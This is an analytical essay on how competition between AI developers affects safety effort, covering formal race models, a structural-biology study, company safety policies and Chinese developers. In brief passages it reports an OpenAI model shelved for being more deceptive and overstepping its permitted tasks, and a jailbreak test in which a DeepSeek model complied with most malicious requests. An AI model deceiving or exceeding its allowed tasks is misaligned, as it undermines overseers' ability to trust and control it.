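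Teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Suppose a team has a capability of 3.5 out of 4 and a single rival. If it knows only its own capability, it expects to be well ahead and takes every precaution. If it then learns that its rival also has 3.5, it has no lead and takes no precautions. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which rarely happens, whereas when they are public, the top two teams only need to be close. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little, because a weak team may then learn that it doesn't need to gamble.

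Governments now publish regular estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models. Under this model of the race, a report that the gap has closed is dangerous even if it is true. But the second-ranked team may not be Chinese, because a leading American company's nearest competitor is often another American company. In that case, d is the distance between those two companies, however far behind China is.

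*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier finding about the number of competitors. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, a larger share of the industry's fixed resources goes to speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A firm that gets more money or computing power may become safer when the number of firms is below the critical level, but above that level the same help makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives.

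In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gets a similar result for companies that choose how much computing power to put into research. Gan assumes a scenario in which three companies race at a pace that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two companies the chance falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. These results depend on the assumed 75%, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

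The two papers differ on whether one firm's restraint would spread. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a firm is worth without it. One firm's restraint also achieves much less in that model than a rule that applies to all firms.

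### Adding luck

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability. If a state's performance is k₁ and its rival's is k₂, its chance of winning is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a small performance advantage of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and more than 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity, so the 2013 formula is a special case.

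More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by giving up some safety. Decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities adds risk. In one worked example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, even two closely matched states have little reason to give up safety, while a weak state can still learn from public information how far behind it is. The warning about publishing the gap in capabilities therefore applies mainly to races in which small advantages decide the result.

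Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness early in a technology's development, when researchers are still looking for something that works, and high decisiveness when a new system is an improved version of an old one. A company that thinks AGI will come from a larger version of today's models probably sees its race as decisive. Trivium China suspects that Chinese officials doubt larger models are the way to AGI. If so, those officials have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

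They also let some states mind a disaster more than others. They suggest that democracies might mind more, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. But a democracy racing a less careful autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, so a careless competitor lowers safety standards on both sides.

### When a laggard gambles

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race is most dangerous when the competitors are tied. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a tie can be safer than a race with one competitor ahead, because their model allowed competitors to wait and learn.

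In their model, there are three levels of knowledge, and each of two states has some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy its technology now or wait. If it deploys, it can use its most powerful version, which it understands poorly, or an older version that is less likely to succeed but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. Each state wants to avoid losing, but it wants even more to avoid a disaster, which would harm both.

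In one example, a state's most powerful version of the technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt, and the version one step older has a 1% chance. A state at the second level can use the older version. A laggard at the first level has no older version, so it must accept the 11% risk if it wants to compete immediately. If it catches up to the second level, it can match its old performance with a 1% risk.

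Whether the laggard accepts that risk depends on enmity and on how well its technology works. If its technology has little chance of success, or if enmity is only moderate, it waits until it has caught up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard is close enough behind to have a decent chance of success, it takes the risk. The leader may then take bigger risks too, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

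A mixed race is therefore safest when the applied side is either content with its position or too far behind to change it. A hostile China with strong models, about half a year behind, might be neither. Setting such a rival back a little further could lead it to take more risks, while setting it back a long way could make it give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as general advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Enmity is the only factor in their model for which an increase never lowers the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another option, a deal in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

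*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about followers. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing safe development or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

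The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players copied their opponents' unsafe moves. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. The results are consistent with the idea that falling behind in a race leads to more risk-taking, but they don't support it strongly.

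### When safer technology invites more risk

Stafford and colleagues show that research to make precautions cheaper can backfire in a race. In one example with low enmity, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither side deploys anything at first, and both use the older version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both sides use their most powerful version immediately.

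Now suppose safety researchers cut the danger of that version from 21% to 16%. Each attempt is safer, but both states now make attempts they would have avoided before. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Economists call this risk compensation. Cutting the danger further would reduce the total risk, since both states are already deploying the most powerful version they have.

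Safety improvements are less likely to backfire when enmity between developers is higher. Bitter rivals use their most powerful systems even when these are very dangerous, so making the systems safer usually helps. Small improvements are most likely to backfire among developers who are holding back a dangerous system and would release it if it became somewhat safer.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version of a related model, argues in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that safety research raises the total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Competition usually cancels part of the benefit of safety research and can sometimes cancel all of it. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce catastrophe risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept their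 pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain. On these figures, safety research is still well worth doing, but developers won't get its full benefit.

### What if the winner doesn't take everything?

The original model has one prize and one winner. Real AI companies can share a market, and customers can switch to a better AI system that comes out later. Gan allows for this with a number for how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. In the main case, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by 2.5. If early arrival matters half as much, catastrophe risk falls from 75% to 49%. If it doesn't matter at all, the risk falls to 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule for every company. Gan chose the main-case value to make the model reproduce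 an assumed pace of racing, which builds in part of this result. Still, the result suggests that beliefs about the prize could matter as much as the number of competitors.

In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and companies would slow to the pace they would choose together. Two matched teams in the 2013 model instead abandon all precautions, because the slightest advantage wins the race. When no company can gain an advantage, that reason for cutting corners disappears. This is a limiting case, because real releases come with delays and companies keep some research private.

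*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause companies to deploy AI too early, but can also cause them to hold back while they learn from a rival's experiments. A company that waits may avoid mistakes its rival makes first.

### What if the loser can also cause a disaster?

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company that comes second may also build something dangerous, and testing may be risky before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and safety fell whether or not the states knew each other's capabilities. A state's precautions slow it down as much as before but remove only part of the danger. With maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, making safety depend equally on both sides can halve the precautions each takes. This is a concern for a mixed race,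 because an applied rival could cause a disaster without ever reaching AGI.

Shared danger can also produce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high they show restraint, even though they care only about profit. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Under restraint, the leader stops a certain distance beyond what is safe and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. The follower keeps racing, which adds no danger until it draws level.

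In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how far to cut safety effort. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to check that the other side is keeping its pace down. Restraint is therefore harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Which case is closer to AI probably depends on whether a developer that falls behind would have time to recover.

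### Does safety have to cost speed?

All the arguments that a race reduces safety effort assume that precautions slow a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and concludes that if aligning AI slows the growth of its capabilities, alignment falls to the minimum that is still viable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) simply asserts that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier.

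Racing also leaves less time for safety research, and a bigger safety budget can't replace that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much technical safety research needs current AI systems, either to study or to use as assistants. If developers replace their models twice as fast, they argue, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. A company could spend the same share of its money on safety as before and still know less about the system it was about to release.

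But some safety work makes products better. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the original paper, one commenter argued that developers will have to be safe in at least some respects if their systems are to work in the real world. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned this idea into a formula:

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, X is the computing power it spends on safety, and p is its system's performance. A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The key parameter, θ, measures how much performance conflicts with safety. If θ is 1, a 10% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 9%. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is negative, better systems are also safer. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few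 people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

When θ is low, closely matched developers stay careful because cutting corners gains them little, so narrowing the gap between developers can make everybody safer. When θ is high, closely matched developers race to the bottom on safety, and a large lead is safer. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, since nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, even when it goes to the more careful developer.

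In AI, θ probably varies with the type of safety work. It is likely to be low or negative for work on failures that customers notice, such as invented facts, and high for precautions against rare disasters. A race could therefore leave a company with a large safety department that spends most of its time on problems customers notice and less on those most likely to end in catastrophe.

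## What competition has done to care in science and in AI companies

The race models predict that developers with close rivals take fewer precautions. To test this, researchers need a field where some teams face more competition than others and an independent party grades how careful each team was. Structural biology has had such grades for years, but AI has none.

### Racing to solve proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a protein into a crystal, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit the structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 of these structures, each the first for its protein, to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect competition.

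Hill and Stein could not observe what each team had expected, so they estimated how attractive each project looked beforehand. They used a statistical model to predict how well cited a protein structure would be in its first three years, using only facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation, but proteins near the top of the ranking by predicted citations (the 90th percentile) were in a visible race about 10% of the time, against 6% for proteins near the bottom (the 10th percentile). Hill and Stein counted a race only if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public, so they missed races that ended earlier.

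Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the months a team may spend growing crystals, and they treat the measure with some caution. Quality was easier to measure. The archive calculates or checks three scores for every structure: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside, and how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles. Scientists can't inflate these scores, and they don't depend on how important the protein is.

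Ordinary laboratories finished structures of high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner than those of low-potential ones, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

The difficulty of solving important proteins does not fully explain why the work on them was worse. Allowing for protein size made the quality gap only about a tenth smaller, and the same laboratory heads did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their other ones. Hill and Stein also studied structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19% of the consortia's structures led to a publication, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so the consortia had much less to lose if somebody beat them. The two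 groups did about equally good work on unimportant proteins, but as proteins became more important, the consortia's quality fell less than half as steeply as the other laboratories' did. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality would have fallen equally steeply in both groups.

| Comparison | Time taken | Care |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months less | Quality 0.7 standard deviations lower |
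| The same, minus the pattern among consortia | More than 4 months less | Quality 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins (more competitive) and other proteins | About 2 months less | Quality 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: likely rival and unlikely rival | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% fewer checks |

Hill and Stein prefer the estimate of 0.4 and think it is probably too low, because the consortia may compete a little too.

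The last row comes from an experiment in which Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing. That group planned to finish a third sooner but to skip very few checks. They were 5–10% less likely to repeat the main experiment or run extra ones. A larger survey of more than 8,000 researchers in ten fields, including structural biology, gave similar results. People may be reluctant to admit to skipping checks, even anonymously. Still, the results suggest that competition could lead a team to spend less time on each check while dropping very few of them.

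The biologists also thought rivals were common. They estimated a 57% chance that another team was doing something very similar, even when the imagined project was only good enough for a medium-impact journal. The archive shows far fewer races, partly because it misses the early ones. If scientists do overestimate their competition, some of them are rushing when they have no rival.

### What carries over to AI

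Hill and Stein would expect the same result in other fields if competitors agree on which projects are valuable, coming second hurts, and extra time reliably improves the work. Leading AI companies agree on what is valuable more openly than biologists do, since several name AGI as their goal. Coming second in biology carries only a moderate penalty. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that beaten teams get 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals. If a penalty that moderate makes scientists hurry, a company that expects the winner of the AGI race to take everything has a much stronger reason to hurry.

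Whether extra time makes AI safer depends on the kind of safety work. Two more months of testing will usually turn up more faults, but the same time spent researching how to read a model's intentions may produce nothing if progress there depends on a breakthrough.

AI companies have a reason for care that biologists lack, because an AI catastrophe would hit the company that caused it along with everybody else, while a careless protein structure does little harm to the team that published it. But biologists can redo careless work, which nobody could do after an AI catastrophe. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at a total cost that Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

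The protein study is therefore good evidence that competition makes skilled, well-meaning people rush. It can't show how much AI companies rush or how much danger their rushing creates.

### How much AI companies spend on safety

Outsiders have to rely mainly on what the companies disclose. The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems took about 12%.

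This figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counts as safety work. It is also a share of research computing only, and Anthropic uses much more computing to serve customers. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share may understate the effort. The same report describes another kind of safety work, in which Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so that look most serious.

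Testing the race models requires a trend, which a single week can't show. Even a fall in the share of computing power used for safety would be ambiguous. If a company tripled its computing power and halved that share, it would be using 50% more computing power for safety than before, but its systems might be far more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its disclosure of these measurements as a way to let the public see inside AI companies. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Staff numbers and budgets are harder to compare, because the same engineer may work on making a model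 more useful and on making it harder to misuse.

Promises of resources for AI safety have been a poor guide to what safety teams received. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its 20%. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have fallen as the company bought more chips.

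Competition also makes safety effort harder to observe. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, had unusually close access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check those conclusions for themselves.

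Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish audited totals. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough to detect a cut in capability research from two-thirds of a company's computing power to a fifth, the kind of change they have in mind. If the 6% means percentage points, though, the error would be as large as the whole share Anthropic gives to safety.

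### Safety promises with exceptions

Some companies have written competition into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The original policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

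OpenAI put a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, but that limit depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

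These clauses permit companies to cut safeguards, but they don't prove that any company has done so. The reporting on testing time comes closer to showing a cut. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous capabilities, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. These explanations could both be true, and a shorter test isn't always worse. But some faults take time to find whatever tools are used, and time is also the first thing biologists cut when they expect a rival.

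In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure, which fits the race models well. A leader that pauses while its rivals continue loses its lead, so keeping a promise to pause alone becomes more damaging to the leader as its rivals get closer. Anthropic never had to act on the promise before withdrawing it, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. The withdrawal still does harm, because restraint spreads in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model when the commitment is convincing, and a company that has dropped one such promise will have more trouble convincing others that it will keep the next.

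Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Whether the company stops would then depend on its own changing judgement of the danger, and competition gives it reasons to judge the danger small.

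In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers are safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't all object to the same thing.

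Anthropic's plans lend the accusation some support. In October the company filed the documents it needs to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This shows that a company many people regard as unusually concerned about safety is racing too, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful than OpenAI or Google.

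### When companies have held back

OpenAI provides the clearest recent example of restraint. It planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. A month earlier, Voss writes, OpenAI paused its largest training run of one kind after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", and some business customers lost access mid-task. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

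A company that always put speed first would have released the model and promised to fix it later. The faults were also relevant to loss of control, so OpenAI was doing more than protecting customers from wrong answers. However, a company also has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that is deceptive or oversteps its permissions.

The delay was probably short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date for the model it had shelved. OpenAI was also in a good position to wait. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and calls Astra impressive. A company whose current product is winning customers can more easily hold back the next one, as the race models predict for a leader with some distance to spare. Holding back a model with the same faults would be harder if OpenAI needed it to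 catch up.

Anthropic has also accepted harm to its business to keep a restriction that a very large customer wanted it to drop. Voss reports that the US Defense Department blacklisted the company in early 2026 because it refused to let the department use its technology for autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. Anthropic kept this restriction in roughly the same period that it gave up a promise its competitors had made hard to keep.

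### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. When a company becomes known for a good practice, some talented people choose to work there because of it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice determined their choice. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques, which anyone can copy without having to invent them.

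There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's recollections. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. More recently, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Imitation is hard to prove, because governments and researchers were pressing all the companies for the same things, but the order of events is consistent with Amodei's argument.

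The practices that have spread so far are mostly ones a company can adopt without falling behind: written frameworks, published test results, and access for evaluators. A company that pauses loses its lead. No leading rival stopped its own work to match Anthropic's promise to pause, and Anthropic eventually gave the promise up. Copying therefore seems to work best for precautions that take little time or money, or that attract staff and customers. The race models are about precautions that slow a company down, so companies can race to the top on some practices while racing to the bottom on others. Amodei concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real".

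He also admits that although a leading company has more influence on other companies' standards, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A safety-minded company could therefore raise everybody's standards and still leave the world with less time to prepare. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The company also doesn't want to rely on example alone. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing so fast that governments need to do more than require companies to describe their safety practices.

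The argument depends heavily on staff who care about safety and have other job offers. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. By October, researchers at the two companies were pressing for more say over safety, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Departures can embarrass a company into taking more care, but they also remove the people who would have argued for more care from inside.

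### Safety at Chinese developers

Chinese developers are a natural place to look for whether an applied programme is associated with greater care. They have made safety commitments similar to those of American companies. Z.ai signed international frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on safety testing and transparency.

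Independent assessments have found weak follow-through. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published grades for eight developers' policies, disclosures and practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D−, but the American companies xAI and Meta did about as badly. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

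The grades separate three leaders from five followers and don't follow national lines. In the race models, a company that is behind has more to gain by cutting corners, which may explain the gap. Followers also have less money, and a company may get a worse grade than its safety work deserves if it publishes little about that work or publishes it only in Chinese. The three Chinese companies are poor examples of an applied programme in any case, given what the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say about AGI.

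Direct tests of models avoid some of these problems. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The gap is very large, even allowing for a US agency's interest in the result. DeepSeek has since replaced that model, so the figure may not apply to its current ones. Even if DeepSeek added better safeguards, users could remove them, because it publishes its models' parameters.

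The Chinese state requires some care that companies might not take voluntarily. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for stronger registration of algorithms, stronger security assessments and risk management throughout an AI system's life, according to aisafetychina. In 2026, the premier's annual work report mentioned AI governance for the first time. At the meetings where it was presented, the industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people", and the chairman of a Chinese security company warned that increasingly capable AI could escape human control. But the plan itself is specific only about everyday risks such as deepfakes, which is roughly what one would expect from a programme focused on applying AI.

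There is little evidence that an applied emphasis makes developers more careful about catastrophe. Nor does the evidence show that it makes them less careful, because Chinese developers are also behind, short of chips and inclined to publish their models, and these factors could affect how careful they are.

### Where the pressure comes from

American AI companies face pressure from several sources, and they have reasons to talk about some more than others. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders say the race between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. These races have different remedies. American regulators could ease the pressure American companies put on each other by slowing them all at once, but they have no such power over Chinese companies.

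Most of the specific cuts in safety effort appear to be responses to domestic rivals. The people who told the Financial Times about shorter tests blamed American competitors. The clauses in the safety policies apply to any frontier developer, and Anthropic's exception, which originally covered an emergency involving something like a rogue state, was broadened so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it. Chinese models are about half a year behind, so the rival most likely to take a leading American company's customers next month is another American company.

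Investors add pressure too. Anthropic warns them in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But in Mowshowitz's reading, the company also plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds like a normal business. He puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it isn't short of money, but it can't easily take more time. He finds that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

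Customers punish a company for unreliable agents, which encourages care, but they also want cheap, uninterrupted access to the best model, which can work against it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a company can take computing power for safety from its customers instead of from capability research, giving up some sales but keeping its place in the race. A company that says it can't do more safety work because China might overtake it would need to explain why it can't reduce its customers' share either.

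China appears mainly in arguments against stopping. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. His others are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. The concern about rivals is a serious argument against a long halt, during which a rival half a year behind could catch up. It does much less to explain why a company would cut a week from a test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after Moonshot claimed to have matched the best American systems, so fear of China evidently did not rule out a delay of a few weeks.

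If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose their best argument against a long pause. They would still have most of their reasons to hurry, because they would be competing with each other for the same customers, investors and engineers.

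## What changes when only one side is racing

Most formal models of AI races assume that every competitor is trying to reach AGI. When only one side is, the front-runner could lose its main reason to hurry. Fear of a catastrophe could also restrain the front-runner more or less than it otherwise would, because that fear restrains a competitor only if holding back would help prevent one.

### When a worse disaster doesn't deter

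It seems obvious that nobody would risk a catastrophe if it were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this can fail. Two states compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V and costs I to build. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each state suffers a loss of D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The first to deploy can therefore expect

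(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other state can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a disaster would hit both states, whichever of them caused it. It therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, costs 9 to build and would cost each state 1,000 if it went wrong, and the loser gets nothing. Going first beats coming second if AGI is worth more than 10, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than about 121. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". A state in this range deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by coming second. If the disaster would cost 10,000, the lower figure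 stays at 10 but the upper one rises to about 1,121, so states would deploy at an expected loss over a much wider range of values.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The damage from a nuclear war counts against attacking but not against waiting, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region today. He doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow them down, since it would only raise their estimates of D. In his model, such a disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, by penalizing whoever deploys unsafe AI or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains.

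All this depends on Tan comparing only going first with coming second. The model has no payoff for both states waiting. Tan defends this by saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In a mixed race, that default is in doubt. Tan also assumes that longer safety research makes AGI safer, so if both states waited a year, the expected cost of a catastrophe would fall. D therefore does not cancel out of a comparison between deploying now and both states waiting.

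### When a shared risk makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, do include mutual restraint. In their model, each of two countries chooses careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A careful country facing an accelerating one still has some chance, x, of getting there first, but less than half. Restraint is stable if

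(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, that gain is 30. The table shows the results for one shared cost below 30 and one above.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 20 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One accelerates | 60 for the one that accelerates, 0 for the other | 30 for the one that accelerates, −30 for the other |
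| Both accelerate | 30 each | 0 each |

When the shared cost is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50 by both being careful. When the cost is 50, a country whose rival is careful gets 50 by being careful too and only 30 by accelerating, so two careful countries have reason to stay careful. But if both are already accelerating, neither gains by stopping alone.

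The two models give the same result when the rival is certain to accelerate. Accelerating is then worth 30 more than being careful in both columns of the table, so the size of the shared loss makes no difference, as in Tan's model. Their conclusions differ because Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that might hold back.

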